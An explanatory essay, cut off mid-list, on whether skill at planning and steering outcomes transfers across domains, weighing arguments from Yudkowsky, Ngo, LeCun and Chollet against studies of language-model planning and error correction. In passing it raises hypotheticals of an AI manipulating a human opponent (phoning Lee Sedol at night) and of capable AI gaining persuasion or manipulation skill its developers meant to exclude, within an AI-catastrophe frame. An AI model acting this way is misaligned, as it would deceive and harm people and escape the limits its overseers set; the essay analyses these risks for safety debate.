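# Is skill at steering outcomes general across domains?

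## What the claim says

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that skill at bringing about chosen outcomes is general, so that a mind which acquires it in one field can use much of it in others. Their standard example is humans. For most of human history, natural selection favoured ancestors who could track prey, find water, keep allies and manage rivals, while skill at orbital mechanics gave no reproductive advantage. Yet their descendants, with much the same brains, planned a moon landing. They chose a sequence of burns, dockings and separations years ahead and worked out what to do if any of them failed. On this view, planning a hunt has a good deal in common with planning a landing, and a machine that learned to plan well in one field would also become better at planning in others.

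Critics reply that most competence is specialised. A moon landing also took centuries of accumulated physics, a huge workforce and years of training for each specialist, none of which the human brain provides on its own.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis pointed to science and the 747 as the work of brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering". The two disagree partly about words. Hassabis meant that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and three co-authors replied a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace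 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people can handle only a sliver of possible problems with the time, memory and attention they really have. These statements could both be true, so the terms need defining first.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent defenders of the view that steering skill is general across domains, divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. They draw this distinction in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

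Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. A naive rule would make the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual colour. The honest answer would then score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while an exaggerated "100% blue" would score 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, because the average score for answering q is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.8. A forecaster also gets the same total logarithmic score for "blue and dry" as one question or as two, first the colour and then the wetness given the colour. Since there is one reality to check against and (roughly) one good way to keep score, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two minds with the same information will converge on the same predictions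 as they improve.

Steering has no such point of convergence, because equally skilled people can want different results, as two generals on opposite sides of a war might. Judging how well someone steers therefore requires knowing what they wanted. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. The claim about generality concerns the skill of reaching a destination, which can be learned before the destination is chosen. The If Anyone Builds It companion gives the example of a driving instructor, who can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

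In practice, prediction and steering depend on each other. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design an experiment, and has to change the plan if it turns out halfway through to need stronger magnets. Steering relies on prediction just as much, since choosing between actions requires some idea of what each would lead to. This makes evidence harder to interpret, because someone who plans well in an unfamiliar field may have a general skill at planning, or may just understand how that part of the world works.

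### Domains and transfer

A domain is a family of tasks that share objects, rules and useful knowledge, such as chess, surgery or sailing. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. Chess and draughts can count as one domain or two, and defining domains narrowly can easily make an ability look general. A domain-general ability improves performance or speed of learning in many domains, including ones that did not shape it. Specialised competence relies on knowledge or mechanisms that are useful in one domain and of little help elsewhere.

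Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another. Psychologists call it near when the tasks are similar and far when they are not. A second page of the companion, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, gives an example of why transfer is hard to see from ordinary performance. Two people move to a new town. One memorises the turns to the shop and the office; the other studies a map. The first may well be faster on the memorised routes. The advantage of studying the map appears only when both have to drive somewhere new or, as a farther transfer, lay out the streets of another town.

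Neither camp thinks people can learn everything. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly by the standard of a good chess program. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that unaided humans cannot play at that level, and they acknowledge that no mature formal theory of generality exists. They treat generality as a matter of degree, where a system is more general when it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. So a human failure at one task does little to settle the disagreement.

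### Knowing, learning and planning

A surgeon who does well at an unfamiliar operation may already know the anatomy, may have learned the new technique quickly, or may be good at turning what she knows into a sequence of steps. People call all three "ability", and they often shift from one meaning to another when arguing about generality.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues for separating knowledge from learning. He says a developer can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. He uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also have worked for many other things. A chess program may play well without that ability, so its strength is not evidence of it. Chollet therefore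 defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, allowing for what the system had to start with. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same advice about assessing generality: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." Goldfeder and colleagues, on the other side of the argument, also prefer to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

The gap between knowing and planning is clear in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model a row of buttons with unknown payoffs and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Doing well requires trying many of the buttons before settling on one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, 64% of their actions were still greedy, meaning that they pressed the best button found so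 far. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average. Further training that rewarded good results narrowed the gap, though the models still explored too little.

Those models are small and now old, but researchers still find the gap. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in grid worlds described in text and found that they often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them, though the measurements do not identify the cause of each failure. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that failure to act on knowledge was the largest source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. In a text simulation of household tasks, one model read the state of the room almost perfectly. Stating the next subgoal, an intermediate step toward the final goal, raised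 its score by 16 points, and extra facts could not produce that gain.

If training in one field raises a system's test score in another, the training may have improved the system's planning or its speed of learning, or it may have supplied facts that both fields use. Only an improvement in planning directly supports the idea that skill at steering is general.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Steering skill is general" can mean at least three things.

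**The weak claim** is that steering in different domains shares some parts, and the history of game-playing programs supports it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts. But a variant of the learning method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. Evidently something in the method was useful in all of these games. However, the developers trained the system afresh for each one, and a copy that had mastered Go had not learned any chess, so a method can work in many domains without skill in one transferring to another.

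**The middle claim** is that training in one domain improves steering in others. One could test it by training one of two identical copies of a model to prove theorems, then having both run a simulated warehouse. If the trained copy ran the warehouse better, and not because it knew more arithmetic, that would be evidence for the claim. Even a small improvement would count as transfer, so the claim could hold for a model that is excellent at mathematics and still runs the warehouse badly.

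**The strong claim** is that an agent cannot be highly skilled in one domain without being close to highly skilled in most others. Evidence for it would have to come from repeated serious attempts to build a narrow expert, all of which either fell short of expertise or produced something nearly expert in most other domains. Without restriction, the claim is false, because the chess program Stockfish plays better than any human and can do nothing else. Its defenders therefore have to limit it, perhaps to open-ended work such as scientific research or running a company, or perhaps to systems that learn the way current ones do.

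The claim is that steering is inherently general, meaning that skills at steering outcomes in different domains have to occur together. Examples of them occurring together, however many, would not be enough to show this.

"Close" can also mean two things. An AI chemist that has never read a contract would score badly on a law exam today, so in one sense it is far from legal skill. If a week of further training would make it an excellent lawyer, it is close in another sense, which matters more for many purposes. A low exam score is evidence against the first kind of closeness but is little evidence about the second.

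The weak claim is the least disputed of the three. Even Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is meaningfully general, recommend building AI around world models (internal models of how an environment behaves), partly because these could help with planning and carry over to new tasks. The serious disagreement is about the size of the transfer in the middle claim and whether any restricted form of the strong claim is true.

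### New goals and motives

Being able to pursue a new goal is different from being able to work in a new domain. A programmer could reverse Stockfish's objective so that it tried to get itself checkmated. It would pursue the new goal skillfully, but it could still only move chess pieces. Similarly, a good driver can head for any address in the country, but all of those trips are driving. Showing that a system can be given many different goals therefore doesn't show that its skill crosses domains. Conversely, someone might learn accountancy, plumbing and planning law just to preserve one old house, which would be skill in several domains serving a single goal.

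The claim also concerns what a system could bring about if it were aiming at something, not what it will aim at. LeCun separates capability from motive in this way when he dismisses fears of superintelligence, saying that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect do the same when they call the destination of steering a free parameter. Their vocabulary can obscure the point, because they also say that very capable AIs will tend to "want" things. *Resources for Chapter 3* in the companion explains that they mean a system reliably steers toward certain outcomes and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it has anything like human desires. Someone could accept that training produces such wants and reject the idea that steering skill spreads between domains, or the reverse.

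### Why it matters for AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main stages in which developers build today's leading systems. In pretraining, a neural network processes a huge, varied collection of text, and often images and sound. A language model learns at this stage by predicting the next piece of text, and each error leads to small adjustments in the strengths of the network's connections. This gives the network broad knowledge of a great many domains. Post-training then refines the network, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, where a program can check answers, the reward can depend on correctness alone. In the terms above, pretraining is practice at prediction, while reinforcement learning is closer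 to practice at steering, and much of that practice is in the few fields where answers are easy to check.

If only the weak claim is true, a company could train a system to be excellent at writing software and expect it to stay mediocre at, say, deceiving people or running a military campaign until it was trained for those too. If the middle claim is true, the system would gain some skill at them without that training, and the practical question would be how much. If a version of the strong claim holds for systems trained like this, a system highly skilled in one field is never far from skill in others, including fields its developers meant to keep it out of, so they could not make a powerful AI safe by making it narrow.

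## The argument from shared subproblems

Yudkowsky expects skill to spread between domains because he thinks tasks that look different often contain the same smaller problems. He asks readers to imagine an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To this Greek, a ship's captain and a smith do unrelated work. Most of what the captain knows about ships is useless at a forge, and a man who has learned to fight with a spear still can't fight with a sword and shield. Someone who knows a little neuroscience might see that all these jobs involve organising a long task into familiar chunks, with smaller chunks inside larger ones, which may be a speciality of the cerebral cortex. They also involve controlling movement in real time and correcting errors along the way, which may be the cerebellum's job. An animal with a better cortex and a better cerebellum would then be better at all these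 jobs, even if none of its ancestors had ever seen a ship.

Yudkowsky presents this as a cartoon of a much more complicated story. Learning to build ships also takes the motivation to keep practising, for instance, and he doesn't claim to have the full list of shared parts. His evidence that such a list exists is that humans outdo chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks, most of which neither species has an instinct for. (This compares species. Whether people who do well on one mental test also do well on others is a separate question.)

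In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Tasks that look different break down into many of the same subproblems.
2. A process that optimises a system for one task, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, finds machinery that solves those subproblems.
3. Machinery that solves a subproblem in one task can solve it in others.

So a system optimised for one task also becomes more capable at others, including tasks that had no part in shaping it.

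Premise 1 alone implies roughly the weak claim. All three premises together imply the middle claim, but the improvement could be large or barely noticeable.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of reuse comes from an older dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. Human brains have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no car-design cortex, so people must design cars with brain areas that evolved for other purposes. This shows that reuse is possible, but it is weaker evidence about how much the reused parts contribute. Because no one's ancestors designed cars, people would lack a car-design cortex whether car design drew on one powerful general ability or on a patchwork of old abilities plus several years of engineering school.

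### Routes and maps

Premise 2 is open to doubt because optimisation can also find solutions that work for only one task. The If Anyone Builds It companion gives the names Alice and Beth to the two newcomers to a town in the previous section. Alice found a solution of this kind when she memorised her routes, while Beth learned the map. Yudkowsky and Soares think some learning is like Beth's and produces mental parts that can be reused almost anywhere.

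Whether a learner memorises separate routes or learns a map depends on what it has to do and how much it can store. Three places have only six one-way trips between them, which are easy to memorise, but fifty places have 2,450, and a map is much easier to learn than that many routes. A learner with an enormous memory and a short list of destinations might never need a map.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed this with Yudkowsky online in September 2021. They distinguished "deep" from "shallow" problem-solving patterns, which correspond roughly to Beth's map and Alice's routes. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, as a vast collection of memorised shallow patterns. One test for shallowness is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that a model could learn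 to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that these two abilities were very close. So even he found it hard to tell beforehand which problems a shallow pattern would fail on.

Ngo suggested that humans in particular ended up with maps because genes pass on very little of what parents know. Each child has to work out the world again, and Ngo thought this made people better at unfamiliar tasks than they would otherwise have been. Yudkowsky agreed. This matters for premise 2 because developers can train a neural network without a similar bottleneck. If the bottleneck explains much of why human machinery is so reusable, humans are poor evidence that training a network on one task will produce machinery as reusable as ours.

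The two kinds of learning may also lie on a continuous scale, as Ngo argues in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. In his account, a system that has to memorise more and more patterns from the real world must start inferring some of them from others, and so gradually builds a model of the world. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, similarly predicted in a conversation with Yudkowsky that rules of thumb inside AI systems would gradually become less shallow, and guessed that Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. Weak transfer in today's systems is a fair guide to slightly more capable ones if the change is gradual, but a much poorer guide if it is abrupt.

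### Red cars and blue cars

Suppose someone proposes to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. Yudkowsky compares this to asking for a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Whatever training finds for driving red cars will also work for blue cars, even though the system may never have driven a blue car and may have no need to. A developer could train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

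*Distances between cognitive domains*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls two domains close if the easiest way to do something in one usually works in the other, and if an agent that is good at the first needs little change or extra learning to be good at the second. Driving a red car and driving a blue car are so close that an agent could do one and not the other only if some extra component were added to block it. Closeness also depends on the kind of algorithm. Chess and Go are far apart for a program written to play chess, but much closer for a person who can learn either.

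People accept the car example because they already know that paint doesn't affect braking distances or the rules at a junction. The example therefore assumes the similarity that the argument needs to establish in harder cases. If the blue car were replaced with a helicopter, the reasoning would have the same form, but the conclusion would no longer be obvious. Someone who doubts that skill at proving theorems brings skill at persuasion can accept the car example and still ask why the two tasks should be as similar as driving a red car and driving a blue one.

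Yudkowsky describes the person who denies the link between red and blue cars as a straw man, picked because the two tasks are so plainly alike. Arbital also gives several pairs on which researchers disagree, such as whether an AI that is good at designing cars would be close to designing aeroplanes. Researchers also disagree about whether the first AI with superhuman skill at designing cars and their software would be at least as good as people at inventing mathematical proofs, and whether it would need to know most of what it takes to manipulate human psychology. Arbital calls such judgments "theory-laden", meaning that they depend on what one already believes about how minds work. The red and blue cars show what it would mean for two skills to be inseparable, but they can't show that any of the disputed pairs is like that.

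### Two biases from the same ignorance

Yudkowsky also argues that people should lean toward believing in shared machinery before they know what it is. The Greek saw too little in common between captains and smiths because he knew nothing about the cortex. Modern people know more but still can't explain how a brain proves a theorem, so they probably still see too little in common. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his estimates were predictably biased in this way. If Ngo knew how humans reuse their reasoning about handaxes and other people to do mathematics, he would find it more plausible that an AI trained to prove theorems could also make handaxes and manipulate people.

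The logic comes from probability theory. A person's probability for a hypothesis H should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after learning whether some evidence E is true:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that proving theorems and persuading people use mostly the same machinery, but is sure that a full account of the brain would raise their estimate to 50%. They should say 50% now, since they already know how their estimate will change. If they instead think the full account is equally likely to raise their estimate to 50% or lower it to 10%, the average is 30%, so they have no reason to change their estimate now.

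Ngo replied that ignorance also has the opposite effect, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Someone who didn't know about eyes and ears, or about the separate visual and auditory cortices, would be much more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

So learning about the brain makes the skills of captains and smiths seem more alike, and sight and hearing less alike. Someone who expects to learn more about the brain can't assume that every discovery will reveal more similarity. Whether they should correct their estimate depends on how likely each kind of discovery is and how much it would change that estimate, and neither man offered figures.

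The two biases may not fully cancel out, because they seem to affect different pairs of abilities. Captains and smiths are usually different people, so people notice how their trades differ. Almost everyone has both sight and hearing, so it is easy to overlook that a person can have one without the other. If this is right, people will tend to underestimate what chemistry has in common with law, and to overestimate how closely understanding the world is tied to wanting things from it. Ngo was mainly concerned with the second kind of pair. He thought that human goal-seeking runs on evolved emotions and reward signals, and that a mind without them would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky objected that even mathematics involves many goals, since people prove smaller theorems in order to prove larger ones.

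Past predictions about how much generality a task requires have been wrong in both directions. Ngo lists chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding as problems solved by systems far less general than people had thought necessary. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an older forum post, adds the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and concludes that anyone who thought in 1956 that general intelligence was feasible should have become less confident since. Yudkowsky's counterexample is GPT-3, which had a simpler design than he had expected a general system to need and handled a wider range of tasks. These cases are compatible. The narrow systems show that a system can excel at one thing without being general, which is a problem for the strong claim. GPT-3 shows that a single training process can produce many abilities, which gives some support to the idea of shared machinery,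 although GPT-3 was also trained on text about all of those subjects.

If the biases cancel, Yudkowsky loses a reason for raising every estimate of what two tasks have in common. He still has the three premises and any evidence for them, including the comparison with chimpanzees. But when Ngo asked him what doing science and taking over the world have in common, he said he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anyone. The argument from bias was meant to help by giving people a reason to believe in the common parts without being shown them. Yudkowsky cautions elsewhere that arguing about people's psychology can't produce data about the world.

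### Tasks with narrow solutions

Yudkowsky accepts that some tasks don't need general machinery. He treats as opposite extremes the idea that driving red cars and driving blue cars are separate skills and the idea that only a humanlike reasoner could play noughts and crosses. Go also turned out to have a narrow solution, although some people had seriously predicted it wouldn't.

Some problems can be solved only with specialised knowledge. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length, called a hash. The hash is easy to compute, but if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the text. Someone could pick a long random text, compute its hash and write a tiny program that stores the text. Given the hash, the program could output the text, which no general intelligence in the physical universe could do by reasoning alone. Yudkowsky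 grants this but warns against concluding that generality is an illusion. No mind can do everything, but humans can learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees can.

Yudkowsky made a larger concession about mathematics. In the 2021 conversation he said that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It would memorise huge numbers of relatively shallow proof patterns through self-play and make up for its lack of depth with a very wide memory and a very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence. In a comment on Ngo's later write-up, he also didn't object to the idea that something might prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics, before the catastrophe he expects from AI.

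That proof arrived in November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found it working with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. It would fill more than 250,000 pages for human readers, according to Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, and Alpöge does not yet fully understand it. Its size might suggest the wide search that Yudkowsky described, but it could also contain deep ideas that nobody has picked out yet.

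But Claude can do more than prove theorems. In August Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the hypothesis. Claude failed to settle it but found a new related result, offered to write the result up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. So we can't tell from the proof whether a mind that knew only mathematics could have found it. The proof also isn't evidence that skill at mathematics spread to other fields, because Claude learned from text about nearly everything.

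Yudkowsky did not extend the concession to science in general. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments to distinguish between them, which is steering in the full sense. He allowed for cases in between, such as an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Ngo thought the range was continuous, so a system could have only a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world.

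### From the weak claim to the strong one

If optimisation can find a narrow solution for Go, and perhaps for the ABC conjecture, a company might also find one for designing computer chips. The strong claim is that this can't happen, at least for some important class of tasks. To get from the weak claim to the strong one, the argument needs a much stronger version of premise 2, namely that above some level of difficulty, any training method developers are likely to use will find general machinery, because narrow solutions either don't exist or are much harder to find. Premise 1 isn't enough, because two tasks may share subproblems, just as Alice and Beth drive the same streets, without a narrow system ever solving those subproblems in a reusable way.

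Yudkowsky supports the stronger premise by arguing that the machinery is simple. In a second conversation, he and Ngo discussed why humans can pursue goals effectively in surroundings so unlike those they evolved in. Ngo thought the reason was either that people can reflect on their own goal-seeking or that the old and new surroundings are strongly similar. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that a very simple pattern "can generalize across weak similarities". He thinks that although the brain is large, the structure that makes it work is much smaller. *AGI Ruin*, an essay he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the claim more firmly, attributing the existence of general intelligence to a "relatively simple core structure" and presenting this as the reason humans can walk on the Moon.

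Ngo asked what successful predictions this theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions mostly look like common sense, for example that people want some things more than others and choose actions they expect to get them. He also said that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. Ngo's challenge seems fair, because people would still act on their wants and expectations if each trade they practised relied on largely separate machinery, so we can't use that prediction to test whether the core is simple.

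Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the essay's arguments one by one in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The item with the red and blue cars was among those they agreed with most, and the item about a simple core was among the most controversial. The second item also includes the claim that alignment, meaning getting an AI to want what its makers intend, has no simple core of its own. The team's written doubts were about that claim, so the ratings don't show that they accepted the example but rejected the theory behind it.

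Even if the core is simple, it might be only a small part of what each task requires. Addition is simple and useful in every trade, but a surgeon needs many other skills. Suppose that designing cars involves ten kinds of subproblem and that designing aeroplanes involves nine of them plus one new one. An AI that had mastered car design might design aeroplanes that crash, but it would have only one kind of subproblem left to learn, so it would be close to the skill in the sense that matters most for safety. If the two tasks shared only two kinds, the same AI would be nearly a beginner at designing aeroplanes. Simplicity makes it easier to believe that the shared parts work everywhere, but we can't infer from it how many subproblems two tasks share.

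Yudkowsky also argues for a limited version of the strong claim by starting from the task instead of the machinery. AlphaGo could steer only through legal moves on a Go board. It could not have telephoned its opponent, Lee Sedol, in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day. To think of that, a system would have to know about telephones, sleep and people, and knowing about telephones would be useless without knowing about people. Real-world outcomes have causes in many domains, so an agent that is good at finding the best way to an outcome through any of them has to understand many domains. A task like running a company therefore requires breadth, but the argument gives no reason to expect breadth from a system that works within one domain, however difficult the work is.

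## Which parts of steering could be general

Captains and smiths plausibly have some skills in common. Anyone with a difficult goal has to break it into subgoals, correct errors, decide what to find out next, give up on approaches that aren't working, and keep the goal in mind until the task is done.

| Part | Input | Operation | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoaling | A goal and the present situation | Replace the goal with easier ones | Subgoals to pursue | The subgoals are no easier, or reaching them doesn't achieve the goal |
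| Error correction | A result and some idea of what it should be | Compare the two and repair any mismatch | A corrected result | The error looks right, or the "repair" spoils good work |
| Deciding what to find out next | Several possibilities and a choice that depends on them | Weigh the value of each test against its cost | A question to ask or a test to run | The true explanation isn't among the possibilities |
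| Backtracking | A failing approach and a record of earlier choices | Return to an earlier choice and try another option | A new approach | Giving up too early or too late, or having no way to undo a step |
| Holding a goal in mind | A goal and the rules for pursuing it | Let them control each action | Actions that still serve the goal | Habit or distraction takes over |

A part of steering is general in form if the same procedure describes it in every domain. It is general in practice if someone who does it well in one domain also tends to do it well in others. "Heat the food until it's done" is general in form, but a baker who can tell when bread is done may not be able to tell when a crab is done. The argument from shared subproblems works only if the shared parts are general in practice.

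### Subgoaling

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, describe a program, the General Problem Solver, that broke goals into subgoals. Its main method was means-ends analysis, which works roughly like this:

1. Compare the current state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick the most important difference.
3. Choose an operator, meaning an action, that reduces this kind of difference.
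4. If the operator can't be used yet, make its requirements a new goal and go through the same steps for that goal.
5. Apply the operator and return to step 1.

Their everyday example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The boy is at home, so the difference to reduce is distance. Driving reduces distance, but the car has a dead battery, so getting the car to work becomes the new goal. A repair shop could replace the battery, but the mechanics there don't know that anyone needs one, so the next goal is to tell them by telephone. The phone works, so the parent can call the shop, wait for a mechanic to fit the battery, and then drive to the school.

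| Difference | Operator | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The boy is in the wrong place | Drive him | A working car |
| The car has a dead battery | Ask a repair shop to replace it | A shop that knows about the problem |
| The shop doesn't know | Telephone | A working phone |

The five steps aren't specific to cars or telephones, so they would work equally well for planning a wedding, but the table would be useless for that. Someone who had never seen a car could follow the steps perfectly and still get stuck at the table's second row.

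The program had the same division. For symbolic logic, Newell and colleagues gave it twelve rules for rewriting formulas, six kinds of difference between formulas (such as a missing variable or terms in the wrong order), a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table of which rules affected which differences. They then gave it the rules of algebra and trigonometry, and the same loop proved that (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. They called the program general because it kept its problem-solving methods separate from the subject matter. However, the two subjects are close, since trigonometry used four of the six kinds of difference from logic, with the same ranking.

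A defender of general steering skill could reply that a good problem-solver would build the table for itself. Newell and colleagues thought this would be easy in logic, where all the rules are already written down and a program could compare the two sides of each one to find what it changes. But nobody has a complete list of what a new medicine does to a body, or what a remark does to a negotiation, and finding out can take years. Filling in such tables quickly would take a general ability to learn, which is different from being good at subgoaling.

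Even the loop isn't useful everywhere. A driver in a dead-end street may have to drive away from the school to reach it, and an agent that only makes moves that bring it closer would get stuck at the end of the street. Newell and colleagues also noted that no chess or draughts program written by then made essential use of subgoals.

A model can still be weak at choosing subgoals even when it understands its situation. The model in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* knew the state of the room but needed help with the next subgoal. But knowing to open the fridge next is knowledge about kitchens. Setting subgoals is a general method, though most of the skill in practice seems to be domain knowledge.

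### Error correction

Even a low error rate can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and its chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task an agent can manage. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s is the success rate we want, the longest task is about

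H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. So catching nine errors in ten lets the agent do tasks ten times as long, whether the steps are lines of code or stages of building a house. If error correction were general in practice, it would therefore make a very large difference to steering in every domain that involves long tasks.

The calculation assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose the agent still catches 90% of its errors but also mistakenly changes 1% of its good steps into bad ones. The error rate per step is then 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls to about 33%, which is worse than without checking.

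It also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, which was false for some language models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it didn't need to plan, or to know anything beyond the dictionary. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model's chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

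Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers, and the models did worse on turn 100 when there were more. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering didn't, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues invented the dictionary task for this study, so the improvement probably came from training on other tasks, which would be some evidence of generality. But the models may just have worked out each turn afresh, because the record kept their earlier answers and not their earlier reasoning.

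Telling the models to check their own work helped much less. Some of Google's Gemma models did better at first, but then filled their context windows and did much worse. Alibaba's Qwen reasoning models hardly improved, partly because checking required the same arithmetic skill as the original task, and they made mistakes in the checks too.

This suggests separating the habit of checking from the ability to recognise an error. A careful pharmacist who takes up carpentry may still check everything twice but be unable to tell that a beam is too thin. Suppose she gets 99% of steps right in both trades and checks every one, but recognises 90% of her errors in pharmacy and only 30% in carpentry. Her chance of completing 100 steps correctly would be about 90% in pharmacy and 50% in carpentry. Without checking, it would be about 37% in either trade, so the habit would still help in carpentry, but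 much less than in pharmacy.

Some signs of error are useful in many domains, such as two statements that contradict each other, a total that is negative when it can't be, or an action that has failed three times in a row. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs by AI agents and estimated that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on a set of questions for general assistants. These are rough judgments made by hand, but an agent that could tell it was repeating its mistakes would benefit in all three domains. Other errors, such as a wrong drug dose or a misquoted statute, give no such sign to someone who doesn't know the field.

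Error correction takes the same form across domains, and the habit of checking probably carries over, but recognising most errors depends on domain knowledge. The direct test would be to train a system to notice errors in one field and see whether it notices more of them in an unrelated one. Sinha and colleagues did not run this test.

### Deciding what to find out next

Newell and colleagues describe problem-solving as using the information one has to explore and gather more, until a solution appears. Someone doing this has to choose what to explore. For example, the parent with the broken car could test the battery before paying for a new one.

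Suppose there is a 70% chance that the fault is in the battery and a 30% chance that it is in the starter motor. A new battery costs £100 and a new starter £250. If the parent replaces the battery first, and the starter only if that doesn't work, the average cost is 100 + 0.3 × 250 = £175. If a test reveals the fault beforehand, the average is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 250 = £145. So the test is worth running if it costs less than £30. If the parent were already certain that the battery was dead, the test would be worth nothing.

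The method is general in form, and a geologist could use the same calculation to decide whether to drill a test well. But the parent has to know about cars to come up with the 70% and the prices, and to know that battery testers exist. If the real problem is an empty fuel tank and the parent hasn't thought of that, the calculation will point to the wrong test, and nothing in the result will reveal the mistake.

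There seems to be a basic habit of exploring that a system can lack even when a task requires no special knowledge. The Gemma2 models that Schmied and colleagues tested lacked it on a task where exploring only meant pressing new buttons. This result doesn't show whether a model that had learned to explore the buttons would also choose better experiments in chemistry, where it would also need to know which of the thousands of possible experiments were worth running.

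### Backtracking

Backtracking means abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier choice. The General Problem Solver did this in one of its logic proofs. It needed to change a connective, the symbol that joins two parts of a formula, and chose a rule that could do so. But applying the rule would first have required removing another difference of the same kind. The program rejected that subgoal because it was no easier than the goal it served, and tried another rule, which worked. It makes sense in any domain to avoid replacing a problem with one that's just as hard, but to do this the program needed the ranking of differences that its makers had supplied.

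Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, provide the most direct evidence on whether habits like this help language models learn. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning:

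- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking;
- subgoal setting, such as deciding to make 8 first;
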